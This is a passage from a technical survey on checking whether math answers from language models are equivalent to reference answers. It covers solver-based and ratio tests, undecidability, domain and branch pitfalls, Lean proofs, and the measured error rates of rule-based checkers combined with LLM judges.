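- x² − 3x + 2 = 0 and 6x − 2x² − 4 = 0
- x + y = 1 and x = 1 − y
- x² = 1 + y² − 2y and 4y + 2x² = 2y² + 2

In each pair, one equation is a constant multiple of the other (the factors are −2, 1 and 2), so dividing out the factor would have shown that they are equivalent without solving for a variable. Pair C is a much harder test of the function, because the function solves each equation for the first variable that Maxima lists in it. If that variable were T in one equation and g in the other, the function would compare a time with an acceleration.

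LLM judges can do this algebra without a solver, but some prompts discourage it. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses a prompt that allows only "trivial simplifications" and lists 3245/5 and 649 as not equivalent, though they are equal. A judge that follows this rule would probably reject pair C.

### Choosing the variable

The variable has to appear in both equations, and the checker must solve both for the same one. Among the candidates, the best is one that:

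- appears once, to the first power, so there is only one solution
- has a coefficient that can't be zero anywhere in the domain
- isn't trapped inside a function together with another copy of itself

In pair C, L meets these conditions in the formula for g, and both equations give L = gT²/(4π²). Solving for L, like solving for g, requires squaring the formula for T, so the checker still needs the sign of T.

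Whether an equation can be solved can depend on which variable the checker isolates. Kepler's equation, M = E − e sin E, which relates a planet's position on its orbit to time, has no closed-form solution for E in terms of ordinary functions, but M is already isolated. The equation sin(xy) = x + y has no such solution for either variable. When the checker can't solve an equation, it should record the result as "undecided", not "not equal", and try a method that doesn't need a solution.

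### Lost and extra solutions

The equation xy = x holds when y = 1 or x = 0. Solving it for y means dividing by x, which gives y = 1 and drops the solutions where x = 0. The checker then treats xy = x and y = 1 as equivalent, although x = 0 and y = 7 satisfy only xy = x.

When solving ax = b for x, Mathematica's `Solve` command returns the general solution, b/a, while `Reduce` also covers the special case a = 0. A checker can catch such special cases by recording every expression it divides by and testing whether that expression can be zero in the domain.

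Squaring both sides of an equation can add solutions. It turns y = √(1−x²), the upper half of a circle, into x² + y² = 1, the whole circle. Solving either equation for x gives x = ±√(1−y²), so a checker that solved for x would wrongly accept the pair. Solving for y shows the difference, because the half circle gives one solution and the circle gives two. Substituting each solution back into the original equation also catches such errors. For example, x = 0, y = −1 satisfies x² + y² = 1 but not y = √(1−x²).

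It is also easy to get the conditions wrong by hand. Benjamin suggests that (x−1)² = y² is equivalent to x − 1 = y if y isn't negative, but x = 0 and y = 1 satisfy only the squared equation. For the two to be equivalent, x − 1 can't be negative either.

When an equation has several solutions, the checker should compare the full sets of solutions. For x² = 1, it should accept 1 and −1 in any order and reject an answer that contains only one of them. Text cleaning can introduce errors before this comparison. The file *math utils* deletes the LaTeX command for ±, so "x = ±2" becomes "x = 2" and matches a reference of 2.

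### How STACK compares equations

STACK, an online system for assessing students' mathematics, uses Maxima but avoids solving. According to STACK's *Equivalence answer tests*, it takes the one-sided forms f₁ and f₂ and simplifies their ratio:

f₁ / f₂ = c

If c is a number other than 0, then f₁ = c·f₂, and the two forms are zero at the same points. The test accepts a factor of 2 as readily as a factor of −1. If the ratio still contains a variable, STACK rejects the pair. These verdicts come from STACK's published test results, with the ratios worked out by hand:

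| Student's equation | Teacher's equation | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2y = 1 | y = 0.5 − x | 2 | accepted |
| y = sin 2x | y/2 = cos x sin x | 2 | accepted |
| x² = 4 | x = 2 or x = −2 | 1 | accepted |
| ax = ay | x = y | a | rejected |
| (x−2)² = 0 | x = 2 | x − 2 | rejected |
| x = √a | x² = a | 1/(x+√a) | rejected |
| s²e^(st) = 0 | s² = 0 | e^(st) | rejected |

The test correctly rejects x = y as equivalent to ax = ay, because dividing by a would lose the solutions with a = 0. It accepts "a = 0 or x = y" as equivalent to ax = ay.

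By design, STACK counts how often each root occurs, so it rejects (x−2)² = 0 against x = 2 even though both have the single solution 2. It also rejects "x = 5/2 or x = 4 or x = 55/4" for a pair of quadratics that share the root 4, but accepts the answer once the student writes x = 4 twice. This rule is hard to justify for grading a language model, which would naturally list each solution once.

Rejecting s²e^(st) = 0 is a false negative over the real numbers, because an exponential is never zero and both equations hold exactly when s = 0. The test can also accept equations whose solutions differ at isolated points. For example, it matches 1/x + 1/y = 2 with y = x/(2x−1), although x = y = 0 satisfies only the second.

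Pair C has the same structure as the pair x = √a and x² = a, with x = T and a = 4π²L/g, so a constant-ratio test rejects it. Declaring the variables positive wouldn't help. According to STACK, its `assume` command can't discard solutions because the test never solves the equations.

A small extension does settle pair C. The one-sided forms factor as

g − 4π²L/T² = (g/T²) · (T + 2π√(L/g)) · (T − 2π√(L/g))

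so dividing the form for g by the form for T leaves (g/T²)(T + 2π√(L/g)). This isn't constant, but it is positive whenever T, L and g are, so it adds and removes no solutions. The constant ratio is therefore a special case of a more general condition, that the ratio must be defined and nonzero throughout the domain. The difficulty is getting software to find the factorisation and prove the condition.

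STACK has a separate mode for marking a solution line by line. STACK's *The mathematics of equivalence reasoning* defines equations as equivalent if they have the same solutions, and lets the teacher decide whether to work over the real or complex numbers. The mode uses different marks for full equivalence, for the same roots with different multiplicities, and for one solution set lying inside the other. STACK's *Equivalence input* describes an option that ignores negative solutions, so that x = ±2 is equivalent to x = 2 and squaring both sides of an equation is not marked as an error. Pair C needs this assumption, but it would hide a mistake in a problem where a negative root is a valid answer.

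### Several equations, and other variable names

If the answer is a system of equations, comparing the equations one by one isn't enough. *Can Large Language Models Correctly Interpret Equations with Errors?* (2025) compares a student's list of equations with a language model's using Z3, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. One equation entails another if no values satisfy the first and violate the second. The algorithm looks for entailments between single equations, in both directions. It correctly treats x = 2 and x² = 4 as not equivalent, because x² = 4 also allows x = −2. But it would reject {x + y = 3, x − y = 1} as a match for {x = 2, y = 1}, even though they have the same solution, because no single equation in either list entails one in the other.

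STACK's test for systems of equations, *SysEquiv*, uses Gröbner bases, which put a set of polynomials into a standard form, much as multiplying out does for a single polynomial. It treats the system 3a + b − c = 2, a − b + 2c = 5, b + c = 5 as equivalent to a = 1, b = 2, c = 3. The test works only for polynomials, and it rejects a system with an extra variable, such as one that adds d = 90, unless the teacher first eliminates that variable.

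All these methods fail when the two equations use different variable names, because they need to isolate the same variable in both. STACK offers a test that tries every way of matching up the variables. With n variables there are up to n! matchings, so the test allows at most four variables, or 24 matchings. The teacher can also require certain names to stay the same. For example, if x is fixed, x = A + B matches x = a + b, but y = A + B doesn't.

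A checker for physics formulas must keep variable names fixed. If it may rename d and t freely, it can swap them and accept the wrong formula v = t/d as equivalent to v = d/t. Problems given to language models usually define their letters, so the checker should rename only constants that the model introduced, such as an integration constant.

### Checking points on the curve

A numerical check can replace solving if the test points satisfy one of the equations. Choosing every variable at random doesn't work, because in pair C, for example, random T, L and g almost never satisfy either equation, so both one-sided forms are nonzero whether or not the equations have the same solutions.

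When an equation already has one variable alone, such points are easy to find. With L = 1 and g = 9.8, the formula for T gives about 2.007, and putting T and L into the formula for g returns 9.8. The checker then has to go the other way, choosing L and T, calculating g and testing the formula for T. Both directions are needed because every solution of x = 2 satisfies x² = 4, but x = −2 satisfies only the second equation. The reverse check on pair C also fails if the domain allows negative T, because solving for g hid the requirement that T not be negative.

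Equations are harder to compare when neither has a variable alone on one side. The homework system WeBWorK searches at random for solutions within limits that the teacher sets for each variable. Its documentation, *Implicit Equations Evaluators*, warns that the search can fail, causing the system to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. It recommends supplying some known solutions and, if necessary, a tolerance.

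The limits alone can cause trouble. In *Implicit Equation*, Lorton had problems with the hyperbola x² − y² = 4. The default limits are −2 and 2 for both variables, and Alex Jordan's reply pointed out that the curve has only two points within those limits, (−2, 0) and (2, 0). These are too few to identify the curve, since the ellipse x² + 4y² = 4 also passes through both.

For a language model's answers, the ratio test should run first because it needs the least computation of the exact methods. If the ratio isn't constant, the checker can isolate a variable and substitute the solutions back. If no variable can be isolated, or the result depends on which variable is chosen, the checker can test points from both curves across the whole domain. A point that satisfies one equation and clearly fails the other proves that they aren't equivalent, but agreement at every tested point is only evidence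 of equivalence, as in random testing of expressions.

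## What symbolic checks cannot settle

Algebra software, however good, cannot decide whether some pairs of answers are equivalent. The best-known reason is a theorem of logic, but it rarely affects benchmark answers. Missing assumptions, answers that aren't formulas, and questions that ask for a particular form probably cause far more wrong verdicts.

### Richardson's theorem

In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that some basic questions about formulas have no general algorithm, even for a fairly small class of formulas. Laczkovich (2025), in *Schanuel's conjecture and the roots of elementary functions*, defines the class as the smallest set of real functions that

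- contains the constants 1, ln 2 and π and the functions x, sin x and eˣ
- contains the sum, difference, product and composition of any two of its members.

Composition means putting one function inside another, as in sin(eˣ). No program can decide, for every function in this class, whether it is positive at some point, or whether it is zero at some point. If the class also includes |x|, no program can decide for every function whether it is zero everywhere, which is what a zero test must decide.

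Including |x| was somewhat controversial at the time, according to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025), a history of the field. The objection hardly matters for answer checking, because any notation with squares and square roots can already express |x| as √(x²), the first expression in pair D.

The simplest proof today relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. No program can do this for every polynomial. Mathematicians established that only in 1970, so Richardson himself used an earlier result about equations that also contain powers such as 2ˣ. *Undecidable problems* (2012) sketches how to turn such an equation, p = 0, into a question about functions. Define

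f = −2 + 4p² + G · (sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₙ))

where x₁ to xₙ are the variables in p, and G is a second polynomial, always positive and growing very fast.

1. At a whole-number solution of p = 0, p and all the sines are zero, so f = −2.
2. At any other whole-number point, p is a non-zero integer, so p² is at least 1 and f is at least 2.
3. Everywhere else, at least one sine is not zero, and G is large enough to keep f above 1 except in tiny regions around the solutions.

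For example, x² − 2 is zero at √2, which isn't a whole number. There sin²(π√2) is about 0.93, so if G is 10 at √2, f is about 7.3.

So f is negative somewhere exactly when p = 0 has a whole-number solution, and |f| is the same function as f exactly when f is never negative. A program that could always decide whether |f| equals f would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is impossible. The argument uses many variables, but a further step reduces them to one.

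Random testing also fails on the same function. Because f is negative only in tiny regions, which may lie at enormous values of the variables, ten random points will almost never land in one, and |f| will appear to equal f.

Mathematicians have since proved undecidability for an even smaller class of expressions. The solution of Hilbert's tenth problem in 1970 made ln 2 and eˣ unnecessary, and Laczkovich (2003) showed in *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions* that π is unnecessary too.

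### What remains decidable

The theorem rules out a single program that works for every pair, but it doesn't show that any particular pair is beyond proof. If two continuous functions differ, a program that evaluates them at more and more points, with more and more digits, will eventually find a difference, so only equality can remain unconfirmed however long a program runs.

Large classes of formulas do have a reliable test. The simplest are polynomials and fractions of polynomials with rational coefficients. Laczkovich proves that polynomials in x, sin(xⁿ) and cos(xⁿ) have one too. Replacing cos² with 1 − sin² wherever possible gives each of these functions a unique form. For example, cos⁴x − sin⁴x becomes (1 − sin²x)² − sin⁴x, which simplifies to 1 − 2 sin²x, so a checker can match cos⁴x − sin⁴x to 1 − 2 sin²x with certainty.

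Equivalence is also decidable for formulas with square roots. Chow's *What is a closed-form number?* describes a theorem of Alfred Tarski, which implies that an algorithm can decide whether any finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A square root fits into such a system because y = √(x²) means that y² = x² and y ≥ 0. The expressions in pair D differ if this system still has a solution when we add the condition y ≠ x. It does, at x = −3 and y = 3, so the expressions are not equal on all real numbers. If we also require x ≥ 0, there is no solution, so they are equal for all such x. The absolute value alone therefore does not make equivalence undecidable; the undecidable cases also need functions such as sine.

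Most benchmark answers are integers, fractions, roots or short polynomials, and equivalence is decidable for all of these. SymPy's tutorial says that simplifying the difference between two expressions to see whether it is zero works quite well for most common expressions. When a check times out, it is usually because the algorithm is slow or an intermediate expression becomes huge.

A time limit still leaves some pairs undecided that the checker could have settled. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) ran every comparison in its own process with a five-second limit and recorded timeouts and crashes separately from rejections. One of the four checkers it audited uses SymPy as its last step. That checker returned a verdict on 87.3% of the correct answers it received in rewritten form. All of those verdicts were right, and parse failures accounted for the missing ones. Counting the missing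 verdicts as rejections would have made parser failures look like errors in the algebra.

### Constants that almost match

If neither answer contains a variable, the checker has to decide whether a single number, the difference between the answers, is zero. Richardson also gave a procedure for deciding this when the number is built with exponentials, logarithms and algebraic operations. According to Chow, its result is correct whenever it stops, and it always stops if Schanuel's conjecture is true.

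The conjecture concerns n complex numbers, none of which is a sum of rational multiples of the others. It states that among these numbers and their exponentials, 2n numbers in all, at least n are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. Roughly, this rules out accidental relations between exponentials, so the procedure only has to search for relations of known kinds. Laczkovich's 2025 article still treats the conjecture as unproved. *Calcium* (2020), which describes software for exact arithmetic, reports that Richardson's procedure has apparently never been implemented in full.

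A small example shows why number theory matters here. The function 2 + cos x + cos(x²) is zero only where both cosines are −1. That requires x and x² both to be odd multiples of π, which would make π a ratio of two odd integers. Since π is irrational, the function has no zero. A program that could always settle such questions would need this fact or a way to derive it.

In practice, checkers usually compare digits, and digits can mislead:

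e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925…

The number e^(π√163) is within 10⁻¹² of the whole number 262537412640768744. Ordinary 16-digit arithmetic can't distinguish them. Even a check with 30 digits and a relative tolerance of 10⁻²⁰, which distinguishes 22π⁴ from 2143, would accept them as equal, because their relative difference is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. But e^(π√163) equals −1 raised to the power −i√163, and the Gelfond–Schneider theorem implies that this power is transcendental, so it isn't a whole number. Evaluating both to 50 digits with a tighter tolerance shows the difference, but no fixed number of digits is enough for every pair.

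A random wrong answer is unlikely to match the right one to many digits. A match is more likely when a model computes a decimal and then searches for a formula that fits it. A wrong formula found this way agrees with the right answer to as many digits as the model used, so the checker should use many more.

### Domains and branches

Symbolic software that isn't given the domain can reject equivalent expressions or accept ones that differ. SymPy won't merge the expressions in pair D unless someone declares x positive, even if x is a length in the problem. Its `cancel` function reduces (x²−1)/(x−1) to x + 1 and drops the condition x ≠ 1. The table shows the domains on which some common pairs agree.

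| First | Second | Equal for | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(x²) | x | x ≥ 0 | at x = −3: 3 and −3 |
| (x²−1)/(x−1) | x + 1 | x ≠ 1 | at x = 1: undefined and 2 |
| ln(ab) | ln a + ln b | a and b positive | at a = b = −1: 0 and undefined (2πi in complex numbers) |
| (1/z)^(1/2) | 1/z^(1/2) | z > 0 | at z = −1: i and −i |
| arctan x | −arctan(1/x) | no x | π/2 apart for x > 0, −π/2 for x < 0 |

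Random points almost never land on x = 1, so a numerical test misses the hole in the second row. A checker can find it by listing the zeros of every denominator before simplifying. If the task was to simplify the fraction, x + 1 is the expected answer, but if it was to state where the function is defined, the answer must exclude x = 1.

Testing at random points can also make a checker reject a correct answer that contains logarithms. Suppose the checker compares log(ab) with log a + log b, where a and b are masses and therefore positive. If it draws their signs at random and uses complex arithmetic, each point has a one-in-four chance of making both negative, and the two expressions then differ by 2πi. The chance that this happens at least once in ten points is 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or about 94%.

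The fourth row involves a branch. Every non-zero number has two square roots, and software must choose one. Functions such as the logarithm and the inverse tangent have infinitely many possible values, and programs don't always make the same choice. *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the inverse cotangent of −1/2. Maple returns about 2.03 and Mathematica about −1.11, which differ by π. Both conventions are legitimate, but a correct answer can fail if the reference answer came from one program and the checker uses the other.

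#### When "+ C" isn't one constant

The case in the last row makes integrals harder to check. Both arctan x and −arctan(1/x) have the derivative 1/(1+x²), but their difference is one constant for positive x and another for negative x. A test that requires the same difference at every point will reject the second formula if the test points have mixed signs and accept it if they are all positive.

Differentiating both answers avoids this and accepts them, but it can also accept an answer that is wrong on the required interval. The area under 1/(1+x²) from −1 to 1 is π/2, which arctan x gives correctly. Substituting the same limits into −arctan(1/x) gives −π/4 − π/4 = −π/2, which is wrong because the area under a positive curve can't be negative. The second formula jumps at x = 0, so it is an antiderivative on each side of zero but not across it. The specification therefore has to name the interval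 on which the antiderivative must hold.

### A test on published formulas

Greiner-Petter and colleagues measured how often these problems arise when software checks formulas from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions. This online reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers special functions, such as the Bessel and gamma functions. Its editors have checked the formulas for years, so nearly all of them should be true, and a good checker should confirm them.

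The library contained 9,977 formulas, written in a form of LaTeX that labels each special function. The researchers split chains of equations into single equations and removed those they couldn't test, which left 6,623 cases. Their program translated the cases into Maple and Mathematica, which tried to simplify the difference of the two sides to zero. If this failed, the program compared the two sides at a set of fixed test values and required them to differ by less than 0.001 at each.

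| | Mathematica | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | 4,713 | 4,114 |
| Confirmed by simplifying | 1,235 (26.2%) | 1,084 (26.3%) |
| Confirmed numerically, out of those left | 784 of 3,474 (22.6%) | 698 of 2,618 (26.7%) |

Simplification and numerical testing together confirmed about 43% of the translated cases in either program. A checker that treated "not confirmed" as "not equal" would have rejected more than half of these cases, even though they came from a carefully edited reference work.

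In Mathematica, 1,784 cases failed the numerical test, 655 ran out of time and 180 produced errors. The main causes of failure were missing conditions and branches. Often the condition was in the surrounding text, where the program couldn't read it, so it tested values outside the formula's domain. In 691 of the failures, the two sides agreed at some of the test values.

Supplying more assumptions didn't always help, either. Adding further general assumptions of their own lowered the number of formulas that the software could simplify.

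The algebra systems also made mistakes. With the reporting of conditions turned off, Mathematica evaluated the integral of e^(−t)/t from z to infinity as Γ(0,z) + ln z instead of Γ(0,z). The translator caused at least one false confirmation by reading a function f, written without its argument, as an ordinary variable. But a mismatch can also expose an error in the reference, as when an earlier run of the same project found a sign error in one of the library's equations.

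These figures don't apply directly to benchmarks, because special functions are much harder to simplify than typical benchmark answers and the Maple version dates from 2020. The finding about missing conditions is more relevant, because a newer algebra system still can't supply a condition that was left out of its input.

### Answers that aren't a single formula

Greiner-Petter and colleagues left out formulas with ellipses and approximations because their method couldn't evaluate them. A zero test also can't handle some pairs of answers from language models, even when both contain ordinary mathematics.

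Families of solutions are a common case. The solutions of tan x = 1 are x = π/4 + kπ for any integer k, but a model might write the same set as x = 5π/4 + kπ. Subtracting one formula from the other gives π, so a zero test rejects the pair. The checker should instead list the members of both sets in some range, such as 0 to 10π, where both formulas give the same ten numbers. Since both sets repeat every π, checking one full period is enough to prove them equal.

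The same idea works for sets described in words, such as "n = 1 and every n that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4". Once a program has translated both descriptions into rules, it can apply them to the first thousand integers. A single disagreement proves that the answers differ.

A checker can handle renamed indices, such as m for n in the product of 1/(1−tⁿ) over n ≥ 1, by giving all indices standard names before it compares the trees. It first has to separate these placeholders from true variables, as the translator of Greiner-Petter and colleagues already does. Renaming isn't enough if the starting point has also changed, as in the sum of xⁿ from n = 0 and the sum of x^(m−1) from m = 1. The checker can instead compare the first few coefficients. The product above begins 1 + t + 2t² + 3t³ + 5t⁴, and any difference in a coefficient rules out a match.

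Some answers are text, such as "no such function exists" or "the series converges but not absolutely". Symbolic software has no expression to compute with, so the checker has to pass these answers to an LLM judge or a person.

### Equivalent to the reference, but still wrong

Suppose a model is asked to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and answers "x² − 5x + 6 = 0", while the reference answer is "x = 2 or x = 3". Both have the same solutions, so a checker that solves each one and compares the results will accept an answer that only repeats the question.

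Fractions raise the same problem in a milder form. In Xin's audit, Math-Verify in its default LaTeX setting accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3. This is correct if only the value matters, but all 2,062 would be false positives if the questions had asked for lowest terms. Xin counts these fractions as equivalent in the audit but elsewhere lists unreduced fractions among "mathematical non-equivalences", which mixes up having the same value with having the required form.

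The test of an answer's form depends on the task:

- For lowest terms, the numerator and denominator have no common factor. Since 12 and 36 share the factor 12, the answer fails.
- For "solve for x", x stands alone on one side and doesn't appear on the other.
- For "factorise", no factor can be split further. Requiring only that the tree has a product at its root is too weak, because 2(x²/2 + x + 1/2) would pass as a factorisation of x² + 2x + 1.

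### Proving equality in Lean

A proof assistant is software in which every step of a proof must pass a mechanical check. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. Instead of trusting `simplify` or random points, a checker could ask a language model to prove in Lean that the two answers are equal. For pair E, the statement would be:

```lean
theorem pair_E (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) :
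    Real.exp ((Real.log x - 2 * Real.log 2) / 2) = Real.sqrt x / 2
```

The first line declares a real number x and assumes it is positive, and the second states the claim. If the kernel accepts a proof, the result does not depend on a tolerance or a choice of test points.

Richardson's theorem implies that some true equations between functions in his class, with |x| included, have no proof in Lean. If they all had proofs, a program could decide whether any two of these functions are equal by searching through all possible proofs while testing the functions at more and more points. One of the two searches would always succeed, but the theorem rules out such a program. This is unlikely to matter for benchmark answers, but a failed proof attempt should count as undecided. The checker can also try to prove that the answers differ at some point in the domain.

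The larger problem is whether the Lean statement matches the original answers. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, separates three questions: whether the statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking software is sound, and whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. The kernel checks only the first, and its result is reliable only if the software is sound.

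Lean's conventions make the third question harder than it looks. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that in Lean 2/0 is 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers. These conventions have odd effects on answer checking:

- The statement 1/(x−x) = 0 is provable for every real x, so an undefined answer matches a reference of 0.
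- The statement (x²−1)/(x−1) = x + 1 is false at x = 1, where the left side is 0/0 = 0 and the right side is 2. The proof needs the assumption x ≠ 1, so Lean forces the checker to state the condition that SymPy's `cancel` drops.
- If the translation contains contradictory assumptions, such as x > 0 and x < 0, any equation at all is provable.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched five Lean benchmarks and their variants for such faults. Their programs reported 4,833 possible faults and proved that 398 were real, including false statements and statements with impossible assumptions. The totals count some faults more than once because several datasets are copies of others.

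The software around the kernel can fail too. Before version 4.20.0, a bug let Lean accept some proofs that the kernel had never properly checked. At least three proofs attributed to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. A checker should use a corrected version and list the axioms behind each proof, since a model can "prove" anything by adding it as an axiom.

*JURY-RL* (2026) uses language models for the translation. One model turns a question and its proposed answer into a Lean statement, a second compares the statement with the original, and a third tries to prove it. According to *Checking the Checkers*, 84.5% of the answers that this pipeline accepts are correct. Most of the errors probably come from translation, since Lean's kernel is very unlikely to accept so many false proofs. The pipeline was still good enough for training. Models trained with it as the reward had almost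 the same average score over nine benchmarks as models trained with the reference answers, for example 35.40 against 35.56.

Proving that a translation and a trusted Lean statement imply each other doesn't show that they make the same claim, because any two theorems imply each other, however unrelated. *ProofBridge* (2025) therefore allows only a limited set of proof steps, so that the two statements have to be close in form. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) requires the proof of each direction to use the statement it starts from, and allows only three standard axioms. Even a proof that meets these conditions is only evidence that the translation makes the same claim as the original text.

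Much of this risk is avoidable when a parser has already turned both answers into trees. A fixed program can write the Lean statement from the trees, taking the domain from the specification and adding the condition that no denominator is zero. The language model then only has to find the proof. A wrong tree would still give a wrong statement, but a person can check the program's template once and reuse it for every pair.

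## Combining the checks and measuring their errors

Graders that handle many notations usually combine several checks. Most start with a rule-based check, which is some mix of text rules, a parser and an algebra system, and call an LLM judge only for the answers that the rules reject. The combination can be better or worse than the rules alone, depending on how often each check accepts answers that are not equivalent and rejects answers that are.

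### Why the rules go first

A rule-based check rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many right ones because it can't parse them or can't simplify the difference between the two expressions to zero. An LLM judge can read almost any notation but tends to accept more wrong answers. Accepting whatever the rules accept and sending only the rest to the judge keeps the reliable acceptances and avoids running the judge on easy answers.

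Suppose the rules accept a share R₁ of the right answers and F₁ of the wrong ones, and the judge accepts R₂ and F₂ of those that reach it. Together they have

recall = R₁ + (1 − R₁)R₂

false positive rate = F₁ + (1 − F₁)F₂

If R₁ is 0.88 and R₂ is 0.5, recall rises from 0.88 to 0.94. If F₁ is 0.01 and F₂ is 0.05, the false positive rate rises from 0.01 to 0.06. Running the rules first keeps the judge from rejecting right answers that the rules have already accepted. It doesn't keep the judge from accepting wrong answers, because the rules reject nearly all of them and pass them on to the judge. Testing the expressions at random points before calling the judge helps prevent these false positives.

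The formulas also apply to two rule-based checkers, such as the pair Meta's team used for CWM. The gain is probably smaller in that case, because both checkers may fail on the same notation.

### What a judge adds and what it lets through

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured these errors on 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference answer. On 1,000 examples, its labels agreed closely with those of two people (F1 of 0.98).

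The table gives the recall of three rule-based checkers on answers from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The last column covers a separate set of general science questions.

| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mostly string matching | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

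Precision was about 99% or higher for all three on the mathematics sets. The low of 0.78 came from the string matcher, and the two checkers that parse LaTeX did clearly better on the same answers. The rules rejected some correct answers, including n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference was C(n, 4), written with a subscript and a superscript, and 45° where the reference was π/4.

Math-Verify's recall was also lower for stronger models, averaging 0.92 for two reasoning models. Huang and colleagues say this is because the hard questions that only strong models solve tend to have complicated answers. If so, a rule-based grader understates the better model's lead.

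They then added judges to Math-Verify. Their precision and recall figures imply the following counts for every 1,000 right answers in the sample.

| Checker | DeepscaleR: right accepted | DeepscaleR: wrong accepted | Skywork-OR1: right accepted | Skywork-OR1: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 935 | 5 | 877 | 11 |
| With an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge | 968 | 14 | 903 | 44 |
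| With general-verifier, a trained judge | 987 | 6 | 976 | 20 |

On DeepscaleR, the untrained judge adds 33 right answers and 9 wrong ones. On Skywork-OR1, it adds 26 right answers and 33 wrong ones. The trained judge does far better on both sets, but its estimated precision was only 55% on Li and colleagues' harder test, so the counts from DeepscaleR and Skywork-OR1 don't generalize to other data.

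The untrained judge helped in training. Huang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on DeepscaleR and averaged its scores over six mathematics benchmarks. The average rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with Math-Verify as the reward and to 57.3 with the combined checker, which added 25.7% to the training time. The combined checker's gain over Math-Verify was 5.1 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.3 on OlympiadBench. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so some of the 2.3-point average difference may be luck.

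#### How many rejections are mistakes?

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer about 250,000 problems four times each, and collected the 226,000 boxed answers that the Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, marked wrong. Two LLM judges from different companies then re-read these answers, and both accepted 87,000 of them (38.5%). People checked 200 of the 87,000 and found one that the judges had wrongly accepted.

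The figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract applies it to all of the model's responses. The false negative rate, the share of right answers that the checker rejected, is much lower. Of about a million responses, the Prime Verifier could have accepted at most about 774,000, so the rate was at least 87/(87 + 774), or 10%. Calculating it exactly would require knowing how many responses had no boxed answer.

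The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. In one collection of Chinese school questions, more than half of the rejections were mistakes.

Xu and colleagues trained a judge with 1.5 billion parameters on 159,000 labelled examples and called it only when the Prime Verifier rejected an answer. This added 6% to the cost of training. They then trained models with and without it:

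| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, rules and judge | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 questions with hard-to-check answers | 58.64% | 68.68% | 62.65% | 69.08% |
| MATH-500 | 72.40% | 73.40% | 79.80% | 80.80% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | 48.19% | 53.01% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.65% | 32.40% | 38.04% | 37.00% |

Most of the gain is on the questions chosen for being hard to check. An LLM graded those questions, while the Prime Verifier graded the other three tests. A model that had learned to write more varied answers could therefore lose marks on those three tests because of its notation.

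### A panel of judges on research problems

*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* shows how much a final score can depend on the second stage. Fifteen models each answered 133 research-level problems, once with access to the algebra system SageMath and once without, for a total of 3,990 answers. The prompt asked for answers that SymPy could parse. When SymPy rejected an answer, three LLM judges decided by majority vote.

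| Outcome | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SymPy accepted | 1,564 | 39.2% |
| SymPy rejected, judges accepted | 747 | 18.7% |
| Both rejected | 1,679 | 42.1% |

SymPy's verdict matched the final one on 81.3% of the answers. All the disagreements were answers that the judges credited, so SymPy alone would have missed 747 of the 2,311 credited answers, or 32%. The share missed ranged from 23% to 44% across models, so a leaderboard based on SymPy alone could have ranked them differently. Nearly all of the 747 were equivalent answers in another form, and the paper suggests that a stronger symbolic checker could recognize most of the missed answers without judges.

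The three judges were unanimous in 97.2% of cases. Kohli's experiment showed that judges often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they were right than it seems. The judges, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were also among the fifteen models tested, so the panel graded its own members. The majority rule prevents any of them from passing its own answer alone. The researchers also inspected 30% of the cases that reached the panel and treated the human verdict as final.

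The top two models solved 100 and 98 problems with SageMath. A few judge decisions could reverse that order, and the paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from small gaps.

### A judge that runs code

The other way to combine the methods is to give the judge tools for calculation. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge with 4 billion parameters that can call a Python interpreter and a unit converter. The judge reads the question, the response and the reference, and decides whether it needs a tool. If so, it writes a short program, which runs in a sandbox, and bases its verdict on the output. In the paper's survey of cases on which existing judges disagreed, wrong numerical values were the largest group, at 25%.

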